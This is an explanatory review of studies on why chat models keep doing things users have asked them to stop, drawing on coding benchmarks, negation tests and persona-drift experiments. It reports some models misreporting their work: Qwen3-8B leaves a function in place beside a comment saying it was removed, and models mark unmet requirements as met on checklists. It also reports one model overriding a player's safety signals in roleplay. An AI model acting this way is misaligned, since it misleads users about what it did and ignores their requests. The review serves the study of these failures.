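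The neutral version helps show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the rejected proposal itself. Average accuracy is 8.1 points lower after a rejected change than with no change, but proposing and rejecting a change also makes the conversation longer and interrupts the user's account of the task. The neutral questions do the same without proposing anything, and they lower accuracy by 4.4 points. Compared with the neutral version, accuracy is 3.6 points lower after a rejected change and only 1.1 points lower after an accepted one.

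The two models with eight billion weights account for about four-fifths of those 3.6 points. The larger models are less consistent, and two of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, did better after a rejected change than after the neutral questions. This difference comes from the coding tasks, where only the name of a function is discussed. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 88% of these tasks with no change, 81% after a rejected name and 58% after the neutral questions. Two harmless questions about a name shouldn't lower the score more than a rejected name does, so the neutral coding results may reflect some quirk of the setup. Without the coding tasks, the four models from DeepSeek, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI score an average of 2.9 points lower after a rejected change than after neutral questions, and the two smallest models score 11.0 points lower.

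All of these effects are small compared with the drop from splitting a task across messages. The eight models averaged 91.7% when the whole task came in one message and 55.4% when the user spread it over a conversation. Adding a proposal and its rejection to the single message lowered the average to 84.2%, so a rejected idea can hurt performance even without any back-and-forth.

To test whether the rejected idea caused the failures, Chen and colleagues looked at tasks that a model solved with no change but failed after a rejected change. Of 748 such failures across ten models, 59.6% contained the rejected content. After accepted changes, 31.0% of the corresponding failures contained the old requirement. A reply can mention a rejected value without using it, so these percentages probably somewhat overstate how often such content caused the failure.

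In some cases, though, the cause is plain. GPT-5.6-Luna had to calculate how much more Jairus earns than Jenny if each does 20 tasks, at $0.80 a task for him and $0.50 for her. The user suggested $0.90 for Jairus, then said the revision didn't work. The model used $0.90 anyway and answered $8 instead of $6. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite mistake in another task. The user raised a car payment from 20% of a paycheck to 21% and confirmed the change, but the model still used 20%.

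Neither version is quite a request to stop. The user who turns down two bags never asked for them. The user who accepts them gives the model a new number to replace the old one, while someone who tells a chatbot to stop doing something often offers no replacement.

### Stating a rule while breaking it

Some programs in RELAPSE-Code contain a cancelled function and a statement that it is gone. In one, Qwen3-8B defined helper_check and added the comment "This was removed as per the latest instruction". In another, it described the function verify_bounds as no longer needed, then told the user it had removed it to keep the code lean.

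Such comments can mislead even a careful reader. Zhu labeled 182 programs by hand without seeing the checker's verdicts, and disagreed with the checker on four. In all four, Zhu had missed that the program defined the cancelled function, next to a comment that it had been removed. If the test's designer can miss this, an ordinary user who skims a reply for the words "I've removed it" will probably miss it too.

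Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (earlier titled *Models recall what they violate*), studied the same gap with rules that the user never withdrew. Each conversation began with a brief for a research project that included five to eight firm requirements, such as limits on resources. Over the next few turns, the user pressed the model to make its proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add another component. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the requirements. The answers never went back into the main conversation, so they couldn't serve as reminders.

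Across the seven models, the last of these restatements were about 97% accurate. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of conversations in which a model restated the requirements correctly but its final proposal didn't fully meet them ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%.

The two judges differ so much partly because most of the failures are mild. Claude Opus scored about nine in ten of the failing proposals as stretching a requirement without clearly breaking it. Human raters, reviewing a smaller sample, found at least one outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals written under pressure and in 7.7% of those written in a single reply. These figures are a better guide to serious failures than the 93.4%.

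Kruthof's prompts also told the models to end with a checklist of the requirements. Of the requirements the judge considered unmet, 229 appeared on a model's checklist. The models marked 223 of them as met and didn't flag any as a problem.

The models could still find the requirements in the conversation and restate them, so forgetting wasn't the cause. But the user's later messages made the brief harder to follow. A request to "add one more component", for example, makes it harder to stay within a limit on resources. Some models may have given the newest message priority. A stop request is the newest message when the user sends it, but a few turns later the newest message may conflict with it, if the user has gone back to a romantic story without thinking about the ban.

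Kruthof's models could recite rules well, while Llama-3.1-8B almost never produced a correct list for Varshney and Yadav, but the tasks were different. Kruthof's models only had to repeat a fixed list from the start of the conversation, whereas Llama had to work out which rules were left after several additions, changes and cancellations. Asking a chatbot what it has been told to stop is therefore a poor test, because a small model may get the answer wrong and a stronger one may answer correctly but continue the behavior.

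### Tests on stronger models

The zeros for Qwen3-Max and Kimi K2.7 Code come from one narrow kind of task. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, tested strong models on a wider range of tasks, with simulated users who correct details as they go. A user might ask for a restaurant in New York and then change that to Brooklyn. After two such corrections, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 97% on school mathematics, from 80% to 77% on database queries and from 65% to 61% on web research. On software repairs it rose from 86% to 90%, a difference of two tasks out of 50.

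Switching to a different task twice lowered scores more, to 87.5% for mathematics and 65% for the database task. So GPT 5.5 performs fairly well when a user replaces one detail with another. Replacing a detail is in one respect easier than stopping a behavior, because the user provides a substitute, such as "Brooklyn" for "New York", whereas a user who cancels a rule outright provides none.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested outright cancellation in *SpecPath*. They gave coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs, five changes to make from real software projects. The final requirements for each change were always the same, but the way the user gave them varied. Sometimes the user stated them directly. In other versions the user repeated them, spread them over several messages, first asked for something else and then replaced it, or added a temporary request and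 then cancelled it. The agents started work only after the last message.

Across fourteen combinations of model and agent software, agents succeeded in 78.8% of attempts with the direct statement and 78.7% with the four other versions, so the route to the final requirements made no difference on average. Wu and colleagues put more weight on the 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct statement. In 35 of these, the agent failed with at least one of the other versions. They take this as a sign that agents are sensitive to the history of a request.

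That may be so, but agents also vary from one attempt to the next. If every attempt had an independent 78.7% chance of success, whatever the history, an agent would fail at least one of four attempts about 62% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because some tasks are easier than others, but 35 cases out of 100 wouldn't be surprising even if history had no effect. The averages are safer evidence, and they don't suggest that cancelling a request caused much trouble.

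Other tests of strong models include rule changes but don't measure relapse. In *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), simulated users add, alter and delete rules over long conversations. GPT-5 did best of ten models, following every current rule in about 73% of its replies. But the score covers only active rules, so it doesn't penalize a model for continuing to obey a deleted one.

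The same is true of *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026), which tested models in conversations of 50 turns. When the user replaced an old rule with a new one, the models' accuracy returned to about its starting level, which shows that they noticed the new rule. If they still partly followed the old rule, the benchmark would detect this only where it broke the new one.

In *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a still newer test, the user never withdraws an instruction. One part gives a model up to three formatting rules at different points in a conversation and checks whether the last reply follows all of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the fourteen models, at 48.4%, although a strong model had solved each task at least once while the researchers were building the test. Strong models seem to have much less trouble dropping an instruction than satisfying every instruction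 that is still in force. This is a problem for a user who bans a behavior, because the model has to obey the ban while meeting all the other requirements of the user, the operator and the story.

### From formatting to flirting

In RELAPSE-Code, only the cancelled request gives the model a reason to write an empty function named sanitize_args, and no company has trained its model to write one. By contrast, a model's persona and training may both encourage it to flirt. The stronger models' perfect scores show that they can understand a cancellation, but not whether they could follow a ban that conflicts with their character description.

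Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many weights as Qwen3-8B, overrode the player's safety signals in most of its "lantern" roleplays. Those scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the result isn't comparable with the rates in the coding test. The villain's role also gave the model a reason to continue, which a list of empty functions does not.

The results for small models also still matter, because companion apps don't necessarily use the best model available. Replika was still using a version of GPT-2 in 2021, according to its chief executive. A model that can't reliably leave out one function after a plain cancellation will probably also struggle with "stop flirting", even before the persona makes that request harder to follow.

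The rules in SEQUOR come closest, among these benchmarks, to what users complain about. Canaverde and colleagues took the rules from real conversations with chatbots, and some concern manner, such as a demand that every response be snarky. However, the researchers removed rules with offensive words and any rule containing "sex", "porn" or "nud", which would have excluded a user's request to stop talking about sex.

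## Whether naming the unwanted behavior keeps it going

A request to stop a behavior usually names it. A user who types "don't call me gorgeous" adds the word "gorgeous" to the text the model works from. This might make the behavior more likely, much as people who try not to think of a white bear often end up thinking of one. If the effect were strong, users would do better not to name the behavior, and repeating the request could make the behavior even more likely.

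### What a mention does by itself

Mentioning a word makes a model more likely to use it. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) confirmed this effect, called contextual entrainment, in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (Liu and Chu, 2026) found the same for whole sentences in tests of 26 models. If the prompt contains "Paris is part of France", a model that has to name Tokyo's country becomes more likely to repeat that sentence. The effect is weaker in larger models.

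These experiments measure repeats of the same words. "Don't call me gorgeous" contains the unwanted word, but "stop flirting" contains no flirtatious line, and a user can ban em dashes without typing one. Entrainment is therefore a better reason to avoid quoting a behavior than to avoid naming it. In many chats, neither precaution keeps examples out of the conversation, because the model's own replies already contain many.

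The experiments also didn't include any bans. A ban both mentions a behavior and tells the model to avoid it, and the combined effect is what matters to the user.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) gave nine open models prompts containing "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of filler, and measured how likely X was to come next. They report that X became more likely in most of the models, especially when the filler was on a related topic, though OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound. However, their main measure compares the probability of X soon after the instruction with its probability after the longest filler, so X could count as rebounding just because the prompt had mentioned it recently. Several of the models, including GPT-2, had no training in following instructions, and the study didn't examine written replies.

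### Bans on a single word

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on 2,500 prompts that called for a one-word completion, such as the capital of France, with and without an instruction not to use the expected word. The instruction raised that word's probability in about 16% of the prompts, which suggests that naming a word can backfire but usually doesn't.

The ban helped more when the word was already likely. If the word's probability without a ban was at least 80%, the ban lowered it by about 56 percentage points on average. If that probability was below 20%, the ban made almost no difference on average. Users mostly send stop requests because a behavior keeps appearing, which is closer to the first case.

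Strongly favored words appeared in 44% of the answers despite the ban, compared with 5% for the least favored words. In 27% of the failures, the ban had made the word more likely. In the rest, it had lowered the word's probability too little or hardly changed it. This suggests that when a companion's persona and training both favor flirting, a ban is more likely to fail because it is too weak than because it mentions flirting. One-word answers are a harsh test, though, because a model that can't say "Paris" has no good answer left, while a companion can leave out a pet name. Rana recommends not naming the forbidden word, but didn't test any wording that avoids naming it.

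Naming the unwanted answer can't explain every error with negation, because models also make these errors when the prompt doesn't contain that answer. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, asked eight models questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which doesn't mention Madrid. The models repeated their original answer for 37% to 71% of the questions they had answered correctly without the "not". The figure was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5.

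Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. This fits Rana's result, although a model might also treat the "not" as a mistake, since hardly anyone asks what isn't the capital of Spain. Yoon and colleagues also examined the internals of four of the open models and found that negation weakens recall of the original answer and strengthens an alternative of the same type, such as "Paris". A model can still repeat the original answer when the weakening is too small.

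### A list that did harm and a note that helped

Varshney and Yadav found a much larger harm from naming withdrawn rules. They had a separate program keep an error-free ledger of which instructions were in force and which the user had withdrawn, and supply it to an untrained Llama-3.1-8B with each request. One version listed only the current rules, and another also listed the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" header.

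Over 300 conversations, the relapse rate was 0.130 with no list of rules, 0.148 with a list of only the current rules, and 0.380 when the list also included withdrawn rules. In a separate set of 240 conversations, the rates were 0.110, 0.084 and 0.333. Retention of the current rules was about 87% with either list, so including the withdrawn rules didn't make the model worse at following instructions in general. However, the model also followed many of the withdrawn rules.

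Varshney and Yadav conclude that any prominent mention of a withdrawn rule, even a negated one, encourages the model to follow it. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, which covers one model and one format. It also doesn't fit the results from the models they trained, which wrote a list of rules before answering. Relapse was 0.254 when that list included withdrawn rules and 0.276 when it left them out, a difference that could be chance.

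Zhu got the opposite result in the RELAPSE-Code experiments by adding a one-sentence reminder to some conversations. The reminder came after the user had cancelled one of the extra functions and before Qwen3-8B wrote the program. Zhu calls the plain reminder a tombstone because it records that an instruction existed and no longer applies.

| What the model received | Relapse |
| --- | --- |
| The conversation alone | 0.135 |
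| An irrelevant note about document numbering | 0.140 |
| A tombstone note that the requirement had been revoked | 0.087 |
| A note that the function was no longer needed, with instructions to keep the code lean | 0.047 |
| A new prompt listing only the current requirements | 0.000 |

The irrelevant note was about as long as the tombstone note, so the improvement came from the tombstone note's content rather than the extra text. The improvement is modest and the evidence for it is borderline. Compared with no note, the p-value is 0.041, or 0.083 after correcting for two main comparisons. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the comparison with the irrelevant note, where the uncorrected p-value is 0.023.

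Zhu describes the more successful note as positive, but it names the cancelled function and tells the model not to define other helper functions. Its advantage can't come from avoiding the name or negative language, so it more likely comes from describing the code the user wants.

The conversations in the first four rows also contain the user's original request and a cancellation that names the function twice. The notes therefore test whether another mention does harm, and any harm evidently didn't outweigh the benefit of the reminder. Only the new prompt removed every mention. There was no relapse in its 378 readable programs, but it also reorganized the whole task into a numbered list, and 6% of its outputs couldn't be read as code, compared with 0.2% for the ordinary conversation.

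### Rejected suggestions

The errors in Intent-Eval give the idea some support. Chen and colleagues found that after the user rejected a proposal, new errors contained the rejected content about twice as often as they contained the replaced content after the user accepted one. But the user never repeated the proposed value when rejecting it, and it still turned up in wrong answers.

A rejected value is the latest one in the conversation and a replaced value is older, so the difference may simply reflect models favoring recent values. It therefore doesn't measure how much harm a negation does.

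Chen and colleagues also tested several rejected proposals in a row. In four models with 7 to 26 billion weights, average accuracy was 47.6% with no interruption, 32.2% after one rejected proposal, 27.1% after two and 26.8% after four. Most of the drop therefore came after the first rejection. Four rounds of neutral questions lowered accuracy only to 39.5%.

### Why the list and the note may differ

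No experiment has tried both Varshney and Yadav's "do not follow" list and Zhu's note on the same model, so any explanation of the difference in results is inference. Varshney and Yadav report results for the list only on Llama. The two models may respond differently because Meta and Alibaba trained them differently. Entrainment tends to shrink as models get larger, but that can't explain the difference because both models have about eight billion weights.

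The amount of naming also differed. Zhu added one sentence about one function, and the model then wrote one program, whereas the ledger came with every request and could name several withdrawn rules. If the model followed a withdrawn rule in one reply, that reply stayed in the conversation as an example for the next, so a small initial effect could have grown. That could not happen in Zhu's test.

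The form of the mention seems at least as important. Zhu's tombstone is one sentence stating that a particular requirement has been revoked. In the ledger, withdrawn rules are still worded as rules, and only the header marks them as not to be followed, so a model that gives the header too little weight is left with a list of instructions. Some of the rules were themselves bans, such as one on commas, so putting them under "do not follow" creates a double negative. On this reading, the ledger shows the danger of wording cancelled rules like current ones, and is weaker evidence about an ordinary request such as "please stop flirting".

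The position of the mention could also matter, since Zhu put the reminder after the cancellation, close to where the model starts writing. Neither experiment varied the position.

### Positive and negative wording

Common advice is to tell a model what to do instead of what not to do. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026), for example, recommends replacing "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three short bullets, and keeping "do not" for hard limits. The tutorial doesn't test this advice.

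Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, did test wording, using requests for answers of an exact length. These are the average success rates for eleven models, where N is the required number:

| Instruction | Answers of the right length |
| --- | --- |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% |
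| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% |
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% |

Negative wording often did worse, but the last two instructions, which are negative, did about as well as the positive one. In a related comparison of nine models, a positive sentence with the number at the end scored 36.7%, while the short positive version scored 54.9%. Clumsy wording can therefore make a positive instruction about as bad as a clumsy negative one.

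Newer models can also be sensitive to wording. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) told coding agents to put a marker comment in every function they added or changed. Claude Sonnet 5 complied in 71.6% of sessions when the instruction said to add the comment, but in only 17.3% when it said never to add or change a function without it. For Claude Opus 5 the rates were 78.0% and 70.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. They tried only one sentence of each kind, so the lower compliance may be due to that particular "never ... without" phrasing.

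Neither of these experiments directly tests the effect of naming an unwanted behavior, because every version of the instruction names something the user wants, either a number of words or a comment. The results are a reason to avoid complicated negatives, but not simple ones like "stop flirting".

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), which is closer to the companion problem, examines personas whose assigned traits influence answers where they shouldn't. Specifying where the trait applied and what to do elsewhere prevented this more often than a prohibition alone, but it still worked in only three of five cases on one of the tasks.

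### Phrasing a stop request

The most reasonable approach is to name the behavior once, briefly, and say what should replace it, as in "Stop using pet names. Call me Sam." The replacement gives the model something else to write, as Zhu's more successful note did. The persona experiment also supports giving the model a direction. Including a replacement is the best-supported part of this advice, but the evidence is still limited because Zhu's comparison between the two notes was exploratory and nobody in these studies tested a request to stop flirting halfway through a conversation.

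It also makes sense to avoid listing every forbidden endearment or pasting old instructions under a heading such as "ignore these", though the evidence for this comes mainly from one small model's response to one kind of list. By contrast, Zhu's tombstone, a brief reminder that in effect repeated the cancellation, helped a little.

There is no good reason to leave the behavior unnamed. None of these experiments shows that a vaguer stop request works better, and a model playing a romantic partner could follow "let's keep things friendly" and go on flirting. It is better to say plainly that the sexual messages should stop. If that fails, it is worth rewording the request once to offer a clear alternative, because a single sentence greatly changed Claude Sonnet 5's compliance.

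## How a model's own earlier replies hold it to a behavior

By the time a user asks a model to stop a behavior, the conversation usually contains many replies that show it. Persona momentum, the tendency to continue in the character or manner of those replies, is a natural explanation when a model apologizes for using pet names and ends the apology with "sweetheart". Several experiments show that earlier replies influence later ones, but the strength of that influence against an explicit request is much less certain.

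### Why a model copies itself

A language model learns to continue text, and in most text a speaker's earlier lines are a good guide to the later ones. A character who says "darling" on page 10 of a novel will probably say it again on page 12. Developers use this when they put sample answers in a prompt to show the model the style they want. The model's own earlier replies have much the same form as those samples, so they can have the same effect even when nobody wants them to.

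A conversational model uses attention to draw on earlier text when it predicts the next word. As *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains, the model computes a "key" and a "value" for every word or piece of a word. The key works like an index entry, and the value holds the information. At each new position, the model computes a "query", compares it with the earlier keys, and draws in the values whose keys match best. Many units called attention heads do this in parallel, each picking out different information.

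Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, are attention heads that copy from earlier text. They find an earlier place where the current text occurred and make whatever came next there more likely. If one reply began "Good morning, gorgeous" and a new reply so far reads "Good morning,", an induction head makes "gorgeous" more likely to come next.

This explains repeated pet names better than it explains a character who keeps flirting in new words. To produce that kind of flirting, attention would have to pass on something more general than the words themselves. Beckmann and Butlin review evidence that it does. They also review evidence that models contain internal directions corresponding to personality traits, which researchers can strengthen or weaken to change a model's behavior. Nobody has traced a companion's flirting through these processes, so the full explanation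 is plausible but not established.

A model's internal state during a chat can be rebuilt almost exactly from the transcript, with no mood stored separately. Beckmann and Butlin note that when a service moves a chat to another server, it usually rebuilds that state by having the same model reread the transcript. Researchers can therefore test whether earlier replies sustain a behavior by editing the transcript.

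### Measuring carryover

In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model that shows a behavior in one reply shows it again in the next. They studied refusal, hallucination (giving false answers) and sycophancy (deferring to the user's confidence or self-doubt instead of the facts). For each of three open models and six sets of questions, they ran 100 conversations of 20 turns, placing similar questions next to each other to keep each conversation on related subjects.

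One study treated each conversation as a chain with two states, in which a reply either shows the behavior or doesn't. Its measure, the trace, is the probability that a reply with the behavior is followed by another with it, plus the probability that a reply without the behavior is followed by another without it. If the previous reply makes no difference, the trace is 1. A trace above 1 means that replies tend to repeat what the previous reply did. On one set of questions, refusals followed 90% of refusals but only 33% of other replies. The other 67% were followed by another non-refusal, so the trace was 0.90 + 0.67, or 1.57.

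The first four columns of figures below are averages over the three models. The last column comes from a smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B, in which the researchers compared answers to the same question after different kinds of reply.

| Behavior and questions | Chance after a reply with it | Chance after a reply without it | Trace, similar questions in a row | Trace, shuffled questions | Trace, same question (Llama only) |
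| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal, SORRY-Bench | 90% | 33% | 1.57 | 1.09 | 1.17 |
| Refusal, Do-Not-Answer | 89% | 30% | 1.59 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| Sycophancy, user doubts a right answer | 55% | 23% | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.20 |
| Sycophancy, user insists on a wrong answer | 25% | 11% | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Hallucination, Natural Questions | 74% | 62% | 1.13 | 1.00 | 1.03 |
| Hallucination, TriviaQA | 44% | 32% | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

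Refusal carries over most and hallucination least. The average trace is 1.31. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, tested only on hallucination and sycophancy, had traces between 0.99 and 1.40.

When Simhi and colleagues shuffled the questions so that the conversation jumped between subjects, the average trace fell to 1.06. They conclude that carryover depends on a coherent conversation, but much of the drop has a simpler explanation. A model tends to treat two similar questions in a row alike, even if it has no memory of the first. If it refuses one question about making weapons, it will probably refuse the next one too. Shuffling removes the similarity between consecutive questions along with the coherence.

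The test with the same question deals with much of this problem, and its traces are 1.03 to 1.20. They come from one model and a small selection of questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the rest. They suggest that the previous reply has a real but modest effect, and that much of the apparent carryover in refusals comes from the questions. In this test, sycophancy rather than refusal has the highest trace.

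Simhi and colleagues also recorded the open models' internal state, a long list of numbers, at the start of each answer. They separately averaged the states for answers with the behavior and answers without it, then measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusal, 15 to 28 for sycophancy and 6 to 14 for hallucination. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, the angle and the trace had a rank correlation of 0.78, so behaviors with more distinct internal states also tended to carry over more.

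When a model switched from one state to the other between replies, its internal state turned only 77% of the way on average. The researchers call this a "geometric trap", in which the model has difficulty leaving its current region. However, the angles stayed about the same in the shuffled conversations, where the carryover nearly vanished. A wide angle therefore isn't enough to trap a model, and may only show that the model distinguishes sharply between refusing and answering.

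Carryover works in both directions, so a reply without the behavior also makes the next reply more likely to lack it. After a stop request, the first such reply should therefore begin to help the user, although all the older replies still push the chatbot toward the behavior. Simhi and colleagues found that the latest reply had the most influence and that the two before it still had some.

### How long a run lasts

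To illustrate carryover with invented numbers, suppose one flirtatious reply is followed by another with probability 0.9. A run of such replies then lasts 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 replies, on average. If a stop request cuts the probability to 0.6, the average run is 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 replies, counting the one the user objected to. Users would then get an average of 1.5 more flirtatious replies after asking the model to stop, and about one user in five would get three or more in a row.

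In this example, the request has a large effect, cutting the run to a quarter of its length. But 60% of users would still see the model fail immediately, and they could reasonably conclude that it had ignored them.

Now suppose that after the request, each clean reply has a 10% chance of being followed by a flirtatious one. A clean run then lasts 10 replies on average, and in the long run a fifth of all replies are flirtatious. The user would see a chatbot that complies for a while and then relapses.

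A long run of flirtatious replies doesn't prove momentum, however. If the system prompt makes each reply flirtatious with probability 0.9 regardless of earlier replies, runs also last 10 replies on average, but the trace is exactly 1. Momentum means that a flirtatious reply is more likely after another flirtatious reply than after a clean one, so a user who has seen only flirtatious replies can't tell whether it is present.

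### Attention to earlier replies

In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of copying in models' attention. The models acted as agents in eight simulated settings, including mazes, household tasks and online shopping, where they took an action, saw the result and acted again.

The model's attention to its earlier replies followed a diagonal pattern. When it wrote the tenth word of a new reply, it attended unusually strongly to words near the tenth position of its earlier replies, and the same was true for other positions. We would expect this pattern if the model used its old replies as templates. As the conversation grew longer, attention to earlier replies kept rising, attention to the user's messages stayed about level, and attention to the system prompt fell.

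Wan and colleagues say only that the diagonal pattern is "associated with" imitation, and their caution is justified. Replies in a maze all have a similar layout, so a model might look at corresponding positions to get the format right. Attention also shows where a model draws information from, but little about how that information affects the reply.

Clearing the history produced their strongest practical result. When an agent had accumulated 12 rounds, the software deleted all but the latest and let the history build up again. Compared with keeping everything, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 54.4 to 68.9 and GPT-4o-mini's from 64.6 to 71.1. Replacing the old rounds with summaries worked about as well on Qwen3-8B. But clearing also removes the results of earlier actions and shortens the text, so the higher scores can't all be credited to less self-copying. The researchers also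 trained models to prefer the actions they would have chosen with less history.

### Persona drift

Other studies seem to show the opposite. In persona drift, a model gradually moves away from the character it started with. In 2024, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that Llama-2-70B, an older model, drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to a copy of itself.

*Persistent Personas?* (2025) examined the drift in more detail by giving models characters, such as Michael Scott from the sitcom *The Office*, and following them through dialogues that could exceed a hundred rounds. Over time, the models used less of the character's typical wording and more of the wording they use without a persona. The paper suggests that the growing conversation dilutes the character description, so the model's trained habits take over.

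Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found in *The Assistant Axis* that models can drift away from their default character. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal states. The roles differed mainly in how closely they resembled the usual helpful assistant. The researchers called this difference the "Assistant Axis" and used it to track models through simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant during coding and writing tasks but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI.

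Lu and colleagues also asked what determines a model's position on the axis. They could predict 53% to 77% of the variation in position from the content of the latest user message alone, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. They conclude that the position depends most on the latest message and less on where the model was before.

If that is right, momentum is weak, and a clear stop request should change the model's behavior at once. But the analysis doesn't fully separate the two influences, as the researchers partly acknowledge. In a conversation about grief, most messages are about grief, so the latest message also indicates what the earlier ones were like. In a stable conversation, there would also be little change between replies to predict, whether or not the model was copying itself. Measuring momentum would require comparing replies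 to the same latest message after different histories.

A model's replies can also drift toward a particular style. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began in similar ways but ended in a style particular to that model, across different topics and repeated runs. The same happened when the two copies discussed the subject without taking sides. When different models debated, they influenced each other's style unequally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

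Ko and Geiping describe Anthropic's 2025 tests, in which more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to almost wordless symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy reflected the other's tone back slightly more strongly. If so, imitating earlier replies helped cause the drift.

### How momentum and drift fit together

A conversation can show both momentum and drift, because momentum concerns the change from one reply to the next and drift concerns the total change over many replies. In a second invented example, a persona's flirtatiousness starts at 80 on a scale of 100, the model's default is 0, and each reply is 90% as flirtatious as the one before. The score is 72 after one reply, 65 after two and 28 after ten, so most of the flirtatiousness is lost even though each reply closely resembles the one before.

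In a companion app, the model may drift toward a different default. If the operator's persona and the model's training both favor flirting, the model flirts by default. A stop request may reduce the flirting for a reply or two before it returns. On this account, momentum from earlier replies better explains an immediate failure, when every recent reply shows the behavior. Drift back to the default better explains a relapse after several replies without the behavior, since by then the most recent examples favor the user's request.

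Some newer evidence suggests that a standing description keeps a model in character more reliably than its past replies do. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models act out characters in simulated stories. With an explicit persona, each model typically kept the character's knowledge, relationships and traits steady throughout. Without the persona, the model at first inferred the character from the story world and the scenes already played, but drifted from it as the transcript grew.

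*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) describes a similar failure in a real agent that chatted with its user on Discord under the name Paul. The conversation history still showed the persona, but the system-level text that normally supports it was missing. The agent began referring to Paul as someone else and denied that it could reach the user on Discord. It went back to speaking as Paul after the user contradicted it, so the history could support the persona, but not reliably.

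If this holds for companions, leaving "flirtatious" in the system prompt may do more to bring the behavior back than the old flirtatious replies do. *Persistent Personas?* found that personas faded in 2025 models, but they stayed steady in *ANIMASK*, so users can no longer count on an unwanted character fading by itself.

Text that a model didn't write can also influence it. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had models debate moral dilemmas and safety questions with an opponent. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7% of cases. Reading long texts, with no opponent, also changed models' political answers, by up to 27.2% for Grok 4. So when a companion chatbot's tone changes over a long chat, its own replies and the user's messages are both possible causes.

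### Removing or rewriting the replies

The best test of momentum is to change only the model's earlier replies. *CAPE* (2025) did this with a 120-item personality questionnaire. The models answered each item by choosing one of five options, and they picked the middle one, (c), only two or three times. The researchers then falsified the history so that the model appeared to have chosen (c) for every earlier item. All the models chose (c) more often, and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely.

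This is clear evidence of cause and effect, since nobody had asked the models to choose (c). It is also an easy case for copying, because a row of identical letters is a much simpler pattern than a manner of speaking, and a model has little reason to strongly prefer one answer on the questionnaire.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, studied a problem closer to what users complain about. They searched 150 real conversations for replies in which GPT-5.2 wrongly carried something over from an earlier answer. Another model flagged 104 of 729 replies for this. The most common problem, with 39 cases, was "intent override", in which the model sticks to the content or style of an earlier reply even though the user has tried to correct it. In a similar failure, a user asked the small model Qwen3-4B to reflect on some code, and it wrote another version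 of the code instead.

The researchers then replaced all the earlier replies with random Wikipedia passages of the same length, kept the user's messages, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. The behavior did not recur in any of the 39 cases. In one new answer, the model apologized because its earlier replies were "unrelated garbage text".

The drop from 39 to zero overstates the effect of the earlier replies. The judge was looking for material carried over from those replies, and there was none to carry over once they had been replaced with filler. A model that ignored the correction for some other reason might therefore not have been counted. The researchers also started from replies that had already gone wrong, and some of those would probably have come out right on a second attempt with the history unchanged. Length alone doesn't explain the drop, though, because the filler was as long as the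 original replies.

*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) included more of these controls. A simulated user gave five models a task piece by piece. The researchers then kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577.

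That average is small because large effects in both directions partly cancel out. On pass-or-fail tasks, replacing the model's earlier replies with a placeholder turned 51% of failures into passes and 15% of passes into failures. It helped all five models choose the right software functions to call, but it made four of them worse at writing code, presumably because the earlier replies contained useful work. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its earlier replies. Making the placeholder as long as the original reply made no difference.

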